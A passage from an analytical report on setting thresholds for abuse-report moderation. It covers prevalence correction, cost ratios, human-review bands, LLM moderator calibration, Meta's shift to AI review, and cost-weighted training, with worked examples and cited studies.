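A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1. The odds are one-ninth (0.1/0.9) at the current prevalence and 1 in the balanced training data, so the corrected odds are one-ninth, a probability of 0.10.

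| Score from a model trained on balanced data | At 5% prevalence | At 10% | At 20% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Safety-Flag's items were also balanced, so a temperature fitted to them needs the same adjustment. Suppose Gemma scores a report at 0.99. Temperature scaling lowers this to 0.68, and adjusting for a prevalence of 20% lowers it to 0.34. That is high enough to remove an intimate image at a ratio of 11, but not to ban an account at a ratio of 1.5.

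It is easy to adjust the threshold for costs and forget to correct the scores for prevalence. Suppose a platform with a cost ratio of 9 and a prevalence of 10% uses a model trained on balanced data. A threshold of 0.5 happens to be exactly right, because a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.10, the cutoff that the cost ratio implies. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.10 without correcting the scores, it will uphold reports with a true probability as low as about 1.2%, as if a false denial were 81 times as bad as a false approval.

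The correction assumes that valid and invalid reports still look the way they did in training and that only their proportions have changed. An organised campaign breaks that assumption, as in the earlier example where 5,000 false reports cut prevalence from 30% to 5%. A genuine victim's report that would normally score 0.40 would score 0.08 after the correction. With a threshold of 0.10, the platform would reject it because of false reports about somebody else's posts. A better approach is to estimate prevalence separately for the posts under attack, so that the correction lowers scores only for reports about those posts.

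### Minimising cost or capping one mistake

A platform can also set a limit on one kind of mistake, such as denying no more than 10% of valid NCII reports, and then minimize the other kind. It needs to do both, because it could meet the limit by upholding every report.

The denominator of the limit matters. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures risk as the share of negative decisions that were wrong, which here means the share of denied reports that were valid. A platform can easily estimate this by re-checking a sample of its denials, but the figure improves when more people file false reports. In the normal week of the earlier example, the platform denied 60 valid and 630 invalid reports, so about 9% of its denials were wrong. During the flood it denied the same 60 valid reports and 5,130 invalid ones, and the figure fell to about 1%, although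 just as many victims went without help. A limit on the miss rate avoids this problem because the miss rate counts only valid reports, and it was 20% in both weeks.

Minimising the total harm from errors suits decisions where the two kinds of error do similar harm and people broadly agree on the ratio between them, as with ordinary insults or most defamation claims. It also suits a changing mix of reports, because the formula automatically raises the standard of evidence for each report as the share of false reports grows.

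That flexibility hurts victims, because their chance of a fair hearing falls whenever other people lie. A limit on the miss rate protects victims, but it means approving more false reports against posters during a flood. The limit makes sense where a platform has promised every victim the same chance of being believed, where a regulator has set a minimum standard, or where the harm is so severe that nobody will agree to a ratio. NCII and credible threats fit this description. Accusations that lead to permanent bans may instead call for a limit on the share of innocent posters who lose their accounts.

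A limit on the miss rate still implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. If keeping the miss rate below 10% requires a threshold of 0.02, the platform is treating a false denial as 49 times as bad as a false approval, and it should calculate that ratio before adopting the limit. In the two-model example, a 10% limit would rule out gpt-4.1-mini. If the true ratio were only 1.5, ruling out that model would raise the total cost from 1,203 to 2,401.

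Limits can also be very loose. According to Horwitz, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta aimed to reduce that to no more than 75% in the future. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. This limit covered scam advertisements as well as honest ones blocked by mistake, so each correct removal left less room for later ones. Meta's spokesman said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

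### Putting the costs or the rule in the prompt

The evidence so far, most of it from medical tasks, suggests that LLMs don't decide well when they are simply told that a false denial is nine times as bad as a false approval.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four LLMs the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. They stated 11 cost ratios in three wordings. The models should have answered "high" more readily as missed cases became more costly, and less readily as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly in both directions. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it. Several models seemed to react to the size of the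 number regardless of which mistake it described.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small LLMs that had to state a probability and choose an action under stated costs. When they answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and half of each model's choices contradicted the probability in the same answer. Written reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the models. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probabilities, although the evidence was the same. When the researchers left out one or both costs, models that answered without written reasoning recognised what was missing at most 43% of the time.

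Larger models do better but remain unreliable. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred the cost ratios that best explained the diagnoses made by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. The ratios the models reported were a poor guide to their decisions. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported ratio predicted 24% of decisions, while the inferred ratio predicted 82%. Stating the desired costs usually moved the models' decisions in the right direction, but it moved those of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the wrong direction in a quarter of the settings.

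A platform has little reason to rely on newer models for this step, though they may well have improved. It can ask the LLM only for a probability, in a prompt that doesn't mention costs, then correct the score and apply the threshold in ordinary code. Anyone can then inspect the cost ratio, and the platform can change it without affecting anything else.

The prompt still has to state the rule, and changing the rule changes the mistakes a model makes. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four LLMs to judge the same texts under three criteria: whether the wording was offensive, whether the author meant harm, and whether the text explained how to do harm. On a collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations under the wording criterion but only 33% under the intent criterion. Under the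 wording criterion, all the models' errors were mostly false alarms, often over jokes, quotations or mild language. Under the other two criteria, their errors on these comments were mostly missed violations. On a set of chatbot conversations, however, most of the models raised too many false alarms under those two criteria.

The models also had trouble judging the criteria separately. When a chatbot conversation met only one of the criteria on intent and instructions, they judged both correctly 6% to 17% of the time. One model decided that a question about how to kill someone and get away with it contained instructions for doing so. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from another LLM's scores, so these rates are approximate. However, the majority view of five human annotators matched those answers on 82% to 98% of a 200-item sample, depending on the criterion. Harassment rules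 often depend on intent, so these results suggest that an LLM reviewing harassment reports may miss abuse that contains no offensive words.

Changing how strictly a platform applies a rule causes similar problems. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 prompts and chatbot answers into five levels of severity and tested models under strict, moderate and loose policies. Even with a new threshold for each policy, one model, Qwen3Guard, had a 19.2% lower F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one. Part of this drop occurred because half of the items counted as unsafe under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one. That change alone would lower the F1 score of a model with constant 10% error rates from 0.90 to 0.82. The rest of the drop suggests that Qwen3Guard's scores distinguish harmless from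 harmful content better than they distinguish degrees of harm.

Ding and colleagues trained their own model to give a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies. The score is useful, but a 60 means that the content is fairly serious, not that a report about it has a 60% chance of being valid. A crude joke can clearly break a rule, and what looks like a grave threat can be a quotation from a film. Severity should raise the cost ratio, while the evidence determines *p*. A platform that compares a severity score directly with 1/(1 + *R*) will deny well-supported reports of minor abuse and uphold weak reports of serious abuse, without knowing what ratio it is applying to either.

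## Deciding which reports a person should review

Under the threshold formula above, the software decides every report alone. Most platforms can also send a report to a person, who can read the reporter's statement, look at the account's history, and often correct the software's mistakes. Reviewers are scarce, so the platform needs a rule for which reports they see.

### A rule with three actions

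Suppose a false denial counts as 9 units of harm, a false approval as 1 and a review as 0.3, and the reviewer is always right. If a report's score *p* is its probability of being valid, denying it has an expected harm of 9*p*, upholding it 1 − *p*, and escalating it 0.3. Denial has the least expected harm when 9*p* is below 0.3, which happens at scores under about 0.033. Upholding has the least when 1 − *p* is below 0.3, which happens at scores over 0.70. The reviewer should see the reports that score between 0.033 and 0.70.

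With a cost ratio *R* and a review cost *c*, this band runs from *c*/*R* to 1 − *c*. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the idea of leaving a case undecided at a fixed cost to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970.

The review price has to be in the same unit as the harms. If a review costs $15, a price of 0.3 means the platform would pay $50 to prevent one wrongful removal and $450 to prevent one wrongful denial. A platform that finds those sums too low should lower the price, which sends more reports to people.

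A review is most useful at a score of 0.10, where both automatic decisions have an expected loss of 0.9, so a platform with too few reviewers should start there. The report's validity is most uncertain at 0.50, but upholding it there has an expected loss of only 0.5, so a review prevents much less harm.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Now suppose the reviewer misses 10% of valid reports and wrongly upholds 5% of invalid ones. Escalation then costs 0.3 for the review, 0.1 × 9*p* for the misses and 0.05 × (1 − *p*) for the false alarms, or 0.35 + 0.85*p* in total. The band's lower edge is at *p* = 0.043, where 9*p* equals this total, and its upper edge is at *p* = 0.35, where 1 − *p* equals it.

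| Chance that the report is valid | Deny | Uphold | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 7.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The band shrinks mostly at the top because reviewers are more likely to deny a real victim there, and that error has a cost of 9. At a score of 0.70, seven reports in ten are valid, so the reviewer has many chances to make this error, and errors add about 0.65 to the cost of a review. At 0.033, nearly all the reports are invalid and most errors have a cost of only 1, so they add about 0.08. The upper edge also has to move further because the cost of upholding changes slowly with *p*, while the cost of denial rises so steeply that a small move in the lower edge makes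 review worthwhile again.

Ruth's report, which has a 30% chance of being valid, still goes to the fallible reviewer. A report with a 50% chance leads to automatic removal, because the reviewer would wrongly turn away too many victims. This harms posters, since half of these removals would be wrong. If training halved the reviewer's miss rate, the upper edge of the review range would rise from 0.35 to 0.46, and fewer posts would be removed without review.

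Bans need a much wider review band. In the invented scores used earlier, a wrongful ban did 7.4 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, so a review burden equal to 0.3 wrongful removals is equal to only 0.04 wrongful bans. At the ban's cost ratio of 1.5, a perfect reviewer should see every case between 0.03 and 0.96, and the fallible reviewer every case between 0.06 and 0.83.

All this assumes that the reviewer judges independently. A reviewer who sees the software's verdict first may simply adopt it. In the experiment with the German reporting form, a single wrong suggestion from an AI assistant often misled people. They were volunteers, and moderators who do this all day may be more sceptical or more tired. If the fallible reviewer copies the two-way rule's verdict in half of all cases, the band shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.19, because the platform often pays for a review that only repeats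 that verdict. A reviewer who always copies adds nothing at any score. The platform can reduce copying by recording the reviewer's own decision before it reveals the software's.

### Predicting when an LLM is wrong

To place a report in the band, a platform needs to know how much to trust the software's answer. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether an LLM moderator had made a mistake.

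The researchers had the LLM answer with a single digit: 0 for no violation, 1 for a violation, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the policy's definition was inconclusive. They recorded how the LLM spread its probability over the possible answers (for example, the gap between the two most likely), the confidence it stated from 0 to 100, and whether it had chosen 2 or 3. A regression trained on items with known answers used these signals to estimate the probability that the LLM was right, and the system sent every item below a cutoff to a person. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the lowest total cost on separate data.

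One study tested nine LLMs, including GPT-4o, several Gemini models and open models from the Qwen and Llama families. It used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, the best single signal for GPT-4o-mini escalated 331 of about 900 test items at a reported cost of $132, more than the $127 cost of never escalating anything. Combining the signals cut escalations to 148 and the reported cost to $38, a saving of 71%.

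Those savings are overstated because the cost formula counts each caught mistake twice. It leaves the mistake's cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost as well. The published figures imply that both methods caught about 100 of the LLM's 150 mistakes. If each caught mistake is counted once, the single signal costs roughly $220 and the combined signals roughly $120. The combination is still about 44% cheaper than the single signal, but it costs only slightly less than never escalating.

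The reason is that Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake, so escalation is worthwhile only if at least 64% of the escalated items are mistakes. About 68% were mistakes when the combined signals were used, and about 31% when the single one was. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the revenue a company loses when errors drive customers away, which leaves out nearly all the harm to someone like Ruth. The same predictor would be worth far more in the example above, where a review costs a thirtieth as much as a false denial.

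The study also weighted every mistake equally. A platform can correct this by using separate cutoffs for denying and upholding reports. If a false denial has a weight of 9, a false approval 1 and an error-free human review 0.3, the platform should let the LLM deny a report only when the denial is at least 96.7% likely to be right, but let it uphold one when that decision is at least 70% likely to be right.

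The gains were smaller and less consistent on the videos. The reported cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but for Llama and one of the Qwen models the combination did no better than the best-known single signals. The tested LLMs are well behind those of late 2026, so a platform would have to retrain the predictor on its own model. The distinction between answers 2 and 3 may stay useful after the numbers are out of date. Bachar and colleagues propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and cases with an unclear definition to the people who write the policy. When a case starts with a report, the platform can also ask the reporter for information. If an LLM answered 2 about Ruth's photograph, the platform could ask her whether she is the woman in it.

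No such method catches an error that the LLM makes with high confidence. If the LLM confidently mistakes the photograph for an innocent holiday picture, it will choose 0, put nearly all its probability on that answer and state high confidence, so nobody will look at the report. In this study, asking for written reasoning made the models more confident without making their confidence more accurate. Poor calibration, described in the previous section, can also move reports that belong in the middle of the band outside it.

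### The fewest reviews under two caps

A platform that can't agree on how much weight to give each kind of error can instead limit how often each one occurs, then look for the thresholds that send the fewest posts to human review. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) did this for hate speech in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. Their system allows posts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to a person. They required it to allow no more than 5% of hateful posts and flag no more than 10% of harmless ones.

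They trained a small multilingual language model on English posts and tried pairs of thresholds on 738 others. Of the pairs that met both caps, 0.031 and 0.80 required the fewest reviews. If the scores were calibrated and reviewers perfect, those thresholds would imply a review price of 0.2 and a cost ratio of about 6.5. But they didn't try any upper threshold below 0.80. At 0.80 the system flagged only 7.3% of harmless posts, so a lower threshold might have saved more reviews.

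The researchers then tested the same thresholds on 3,017 posts in three versions: English, a mixture of Tamil and English, and Tamil alone. Many people in South India and elsewhere write in such mixtures, often spelling the Tamil words in Latin letters.

| | English | Tamil and English mixed | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
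| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from English | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing the languages changed more than a quarter of the decisions, more than doubled the review load and pushed false flags above their cap. The system allowed the English sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" but flagged its mixed-language version. It sent an English sentence defending Muslims to a reviewer but flagged the mixed version automatically. Of the harmless posts that got human review in English, 28% were flagged automatically when the languages were mixed.

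The first two rows of the Tamil column look safe because the system meets both caps, but it does so by sending nearly two-thirds of the posts to people. Another model in the study sent every post to review in both English and the mixture, so it made no automatic errors. Caps like these cover only the software's decisions, and they offer little protection if nobody on the review team reads Tamil or if the posts wait for days.

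Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard that runs the system on two versions of each post and escalates whenever the decisions differ. On the mixed posts, this cut false flags from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate from 1.1% to 0.3%, but raised the share sent to review from 29.7% to 35.5%. A platform would need a translation of each post, and the study didn't test how translation errors would affect the result. Software generated the mixed posts, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them as faulty, so real posts may be harder. A larger model would probably do better in Tamil, but a platform should still choose and check its thresholds separately for each language and for common language mixtures.

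### When the queue is full

On a busy day, each report that joins the review queue delays the ones behind it. The discussion so far has left out this delay by treating the burden of a review as fixed. Lykouris and Weng built a mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, posts arrive one at a time, and the software is given only each post's type and, at first, how harm varies within that type. It decides whether to keep the post up for now, whether to put it in the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer should take next. The reviewer is always right and can reverse the software's decision. Each post has a lifetime, after which a review achieves nothing.

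For each post, the software estimates the total harm it expects over the post's lifetime if it decides alone, then multiplies this by a fixed weight. It adds the post to the review queue only if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of that type already waiting. If the weighted harm is 8 for threats and 3 for insults, a threat can join when eight or fewer threats are waiting, but an insult can join only when three or fewer insults are. Reviewers then take posts of the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long each type takes to review.

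Fixed thresholds on average harm can also select the wrong posts for human review. A type of post that is harmless on average may vary so much in harm that it needs review more than a borderline type whose posts are all alike.

The model's effect on the earlier rule is to raise the price of a review as the queue grows.

| Price of a review | Band for a perfect reviewer | Band for the fallible reviewer |
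|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 to 0.90 | 0.018 to 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 to 0.70 | 0.043 to 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 to 0.40 | 0.080 to 0.19 |
| 0.9 | None | None |

The platform should have people review a far larger share of reports than usual when few are coming in, and only those with scores near 0.10 when volume is very high.

Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods in which reviewers could handle about 75% of arriving posts most of the time but only 17% during regular shortages. Their rule, which accounts for the length of the queue, did almost as well as an idealised benchmark, and five policies that ignored the queue's length did much worse. They also proved that if a platform relies only on software, or sends every post to people, the extra loss can grow in proportion to posts' lifetimes. Under their rule, the guaranteed limit on that loss grows with the square root of the lifetime, so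 it doubles when lifetimes quadruple.

A second simulation shows how an error can become permanent. The software had to learn about each type of post from reviewers' decisions. One type was harmful 95% of the time, but another type always had the longer queue. Under a standard learning rule, reviewers therefore never saw a post of the first type, and the software never learned to remove it. Mistakes that software makes with high confidence on a real platform can last for the same reason, since the reports it denies on its own produce no human decisions to learn from. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a separate priority lane, which holds at most one post at a time, for types on which the software has too little data.

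The model generously assumes that reviewers are always right, and it treats each post's harm as steady over its lifetime. Most views come early, which makes waiting worse. Suppose Ruth reports her photograph two hours after it appears, it stays visible, and a perfect reviewer reaches it at hour 48. On the rough curve used earlier, about 70% of the views that an instant removal would have prevented have already happened by then. If harm follows views, the expected loss from escalation is 0.3 + 6.3*p*. At a score of 0.10 that is 0.93, more than for either automatic decision, and review isn't the best choice at any other score either. If the photograph stays visible, review stops being worthwhile once the wait exceeds about 33 hours.

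Hiding the photograph during the wait solves most of this. If hiding it for two days does 0.05 units of harm to an innocent poster, the band for a perfect reviewer runs from 0.039 to 0.68, almost as wide as before.

### How many reviewers it takes

In 2023 Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. How much difference human review can make at that scale depends on how well the software chooses which posts people review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for Twitter, now X, using tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages.

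About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later. Software couldn't find most of the hateful tweets at any threshold without also flagging many harmless ones, and neither could GPT-5.1. On average, 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets contained insults or profanity that didn't target a protected group. A platform that removed everything above a very high score would therefore still wrongly remove many tweets.

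The software was much better at ranking. Half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%, so a reviewer who worked through that group would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they picked tweets at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team that started with tweets that had both a high hate score and many early likes, replies and shares. Three people reviewed each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour each, so the team completed about 267 tweets per reviewer in an eight-hour day. They used the staffing numbers that X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. The simulated team prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, on average across the six languages with reported staffing.

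Protection varied widely around the average. Users writing in English, French and German got meaningful protection, while those writing in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese got almost none. Around 1,000 reviewers would have prevented most of the exposure in German, but a similar result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many, because there were far more tweets and the software ranked them less well.

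Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, or $66 million. At the assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would pay for roughly 1,100 reviewers on duty every day of the year. Covering all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue. Tonneau and colleagues compare this with Britain's maximum fine of 10% of worldwide revenue and conclude that hate speech stays up because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the reviewers, but the fine gives it a reason to hire them only if a large fine is likely. German tweets were no more likely to be removed than others, although Germany already had a law with fines of up to €50 million.

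The simulation assumes that reviewers reach each tweet soon after it appears and make no mistakes. Having three people read each tweet makes the second assumption more plausible, but three readings cost 0.9 units at the prices used above. That is the most a perfect decision can save on an ordinary removal, so three readings make more sense for bans.

Reports of abuse should need far fewer people than this. In the normal week from the earlier example, 30% of reports were valid, so a reviewer would find a valid one in every three or four without any ranking. Ranking by engagement would be a mistake for many reports. A threat in a private message, for example, reaches only one person, so it would go to the back of the queue.

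### Meta moves review from people to software

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators. Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It expected them to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams.

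Meta said people would keep a key role in decisions about reports to law enforcement, as well as in the appeals against disabled accounts mentioned earlier. Both fit the rule above, since a mistake in either direction can do great harm and the effort of a review is small by comparison. But if a person reviews only the appeal, the ban is already in place, and a shop may have been closed for weeks. Meta's examples also don't include reports of NCII, where a false denial does the most harm.

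The change soon moved faster than "the next few years" had suggested. By June, AI had reached the 50% share of reviews mentioned earlier, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which cites Axios. Meta wants AI to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by heise online. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denies this.

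Meta was cutting its own staff at the same time. In March, RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* cited a Reuters report of planned layoffs of 20% or more, which a company spokesperson called speculative. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including members of its integrity teams, which work against abuse and manipulation. APC, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the cuts will be felt most in countries where online abuse has already led to persecution offline.

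In November, Meta employees described the results to the Guardian. According to Harrison Dupré's account of those interviews, they spoke of "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case, even for users who knew somebody at Meta.

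Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of political bias in enforcement are baseless. It also cited the test results described earlier and pointed out that users can appeal. The reply doesn't settle the employees' complaint, which was about difficult cases and how they reach a person. Meta's overall averages don't measure that. However, the employees are anonymous, and their accounts can't show how often the problems they describe occur.

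The two sides differ most clearly on language. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and adapt quickly to slang and regional code words. That conflicts with the employees' complaint about wrongful removals in languages other than English. The Tamil experiment found an error of that kind, though in a far smaller model. Meta could answer the complaint by publishing how many reports people review in each language and how often they disagree with the software.

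TechRound, citing Meta's integrity report for early 2025, reports that the company also uses LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. This matches the three-way rule for very low scores, and it frees reviewers for harder cases. It is safe only if the confidence is justified, and Meta can't learn that from its reviewers because they no longer see those posts.

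Fewer human decisions may eventually weaken the software too. heise online reports that Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If software handles nine-tenths of the work in a category, new human decisions will become scarce unless Meta keeps paying people to judge some of the cases that the software classifies with high confidence.

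## Training a model when one mistake is worse than the other

Reviewers' decisions also serve as training examples, and a platform that trains its own model can build the cost ratio into the training. The obvious ways of doing this can easily go wrong, sometimes without any sign in the training metrics.

### Weighting the loss or moving the threshold

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows when the model gives a valid report a low score or an invalid one a high score. If a false denial is nine times as bad as a false approval, an engineer can multiply the loss on every valid report by nine. Suppose 100 reports look identical to the model and 10 of them are valid. With the weights, those 10 count as 90, the same as the 90 invalid ones, so the model scores all 100 at 0.50. In general, a report with a true probability *p* of being valid gets the score

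*Rp* / (*Rp* + 1 − *p*),

where *R* is the cost ratio. Upholding everything that scores above 0.50 then gives the same decisions as training without weights and cutting at 0.10, the threshold that the earlier formula gives for a ratio of 9.

Elkan proved a corresponding rule for changing the mix of training examples. Keeping only a random ninth of the invalid reports has the same effect as the ninefold weights. But Elkan advised against both weighting and changing the mix, and recommended training on the unaltered data and using the costs to set the threshold, because a new mix barely changed what the standard methods of 2001 learned. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, models valid and invalid reports separately, so a new mix changes only its estimate of how common each kind is. Keeping costs out of training also lets a platform change the cost ratio, or use different ratios for removals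 and bans, without retraining.

A platform that uses both methods counts the cost twice.

| | Cut at 0.50 | Cut at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | Upholds above 50% | Upholds above 10% |
| Trained with ninefold weights | Upholds above 10% | Upholds above 1.2% |

In the bottom right cell, a score of 0.10 means odds of one to nine. The weights had already multiplied the true odds by nine, so the true odds are one to 81, a probability of about 0.012. That implies a cost ratio of 81, as in the earlier example of a platform that lowered its threshold but forgot to correct for prevalence. Adjusting both the weights and the threshold is an easy mistake when one team trains the model and another sets the threshold. If the first team had also balanced the training data, although only 10% of incoming reports are valid, the odds would be off by another factor of nine and the platform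 would uphold reports with as little as a 0.14% chance of being valid.

Double counting shows up in a calibration check. If only about 1% of the reports that score 0.10 turn out to be valid, some factor has been counted twice. Dividing each score's odds by the extra factor corrects the scores without retraining.

### When the two methods give different models

The equivalence holds only if the model can represent the true probabilities. Suppose 20 of 100 harassment reports are valid and a very small model can use only one clue. Ten of the valid reports and none of the invalid ones concern a caption with a slur. In 18 of the valid reports and 20 of the invalid ones, the two accounts used to follow each other.

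| What the model does | False denials | False approvals | Cost at a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds if there is a slur | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Upholds if the accounts followed each other | 2 | 20 | 38 |
| Upholds everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Ordinary training selects the slur as its clue because that gives 10 errors, while the other clue gives 22. Lowering the threshold afterwards doesn't fix this model. Of the 90 reports without a slur, 10 (11%) are valid, so a threshold of 0.10 upholds every report, for a total weighted error of 80. Training with ninefold weights selects the other clue and reduces the total to 38. A larger model would use both clues, and most of the difference between the methods would disappear.

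Real experiments give less reason to favour weighting. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of including a separate cost for each example in training, and the differences were small and inconsistent. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, weighting raised the measured cost of errors from 10.39% to 11.08% when the researchers kept the model's image features fixed, but lowered it from 9.34% to 8.77% when they trained the whole model. Weighting therefore hurt the more limited model, the reverse of the example above. Perhaps the fixed features contained no information about which errors had high costs. Training the whole model also reduced the cost by more than any weighting scheme did with fixed features.

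The same pattern is clearer in the triage of patient messages, where a better model reduced severe errors and the choice of weights hardly mattered. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports that conventional trained classifiers had severe under-triage rates of 27% to 31%, meaning that they rated cases at least two levels less urgent than they were. The rates stayed in that range with balanced weights. The four leading LLM setups made no such errors on the test set.

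Weighting also makes a small dataset effectively smaller. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are valid, and each valid one is given nine times the weight of the others. The weighted set then carries about as much information as 360 unweighted reports, by a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. A wrong label on a valid report also counts nine times. If a very large model has memorised the right answer to every example in a small dataset, its loss is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by nine changes almost nothing.

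### LLMs that give a verdict without a usable score

Moving the threshold requires a score, and an LLM that answers "valid" or "invalid" may not supply a good one. The model's internal activity can still contain the information needed to compute one. In the diabetes experiment described earlier, where LLMs mostly failed to act on stated costs, Liu and colleagues used a simple linear formula to estimate a patient's risk from this activity, about as accurately as conventional classifiers do. A platform that runs an open-weight model could train such a formula on its own reports and apply the threshold to the resulting score.

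The scoring problem also appeared in moderation work at Meta. For *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three tasks drawn from Meta's production data, with the policy in the prompt. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The reasoning had usually already stated the conclusion, so the probability of the final word was close to 0 or 1 however doubtful the case. With scores like that, moving the threshold changes hardly any decisions.

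One remedy is to have the model judge the same case several times and average the scores. If three readings of Ruth's report give 0.01 and a fourth gives 0.99, the average is about 0.26, which is enough to remove the photograph at a threshold of 0.10, although most single readings would have led to a denial. On one of Meta's tasks, four readings raised recall by five percentage points at a threshold where 90% of removals were right, and further readings added nothing. But an average of only four readings is a coarse measure. At a threshold of 8.3%, one favourable reading in four is enough for removal, so a report that gets a favourable reading only 5% of the time has a 19% chance of succeeding.

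The other remedy helped far more on the task where the team tried it, raising recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. The model made a first decision, answered specific questions about the evidence, such as whether the content contained a web address, and then decided again.

### Learning from denials that nobody checked

Past decisions are the easiest labels for a platform to get, but they include its past mistakes. If the platform wrongly denied Ruth's report and recorded it as invalid, a model trained on that record learns that a bland caption means no violation. It then denies the next report like hers, producing another wrong label. The usual accuracy test won't reveal this because its labels come from the same decisions. Wrongful removals are somewhat easier to discover, since a poster who loses an account has a strong reason to object, while several of the victim-survivors interviewed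 earlier simply left.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of denied reports and a sample of upheld ones, and to weight each rechecked report by the number of reports it represents. If a platform has upheld 2,000 reports and denied 8,000, and rechecks 400 of each, every rechecked upheld report gets a weight of 5 and every rechecked denied report gets a weight of 20.

| Past decision | Reports | Rechecked | Valid on recheck | Weight | Estimated valid reports |
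|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2,000 | 400 | 360 | 5 | 1,800 |
| Denied | 8,000 | 400 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

A model trained on past decisions would estimate that 20% of reports are valid. Training it on the 800 rechecked reports without weights would raise that estimate to 50%, because the sample contains far too many removals. With the weights, the estimate is 26%, and the training data also includes 40 valid reports that the old system rejected. The same sample helps to estimate the miss rate, and the 40 people who filed those reports get a late answer.

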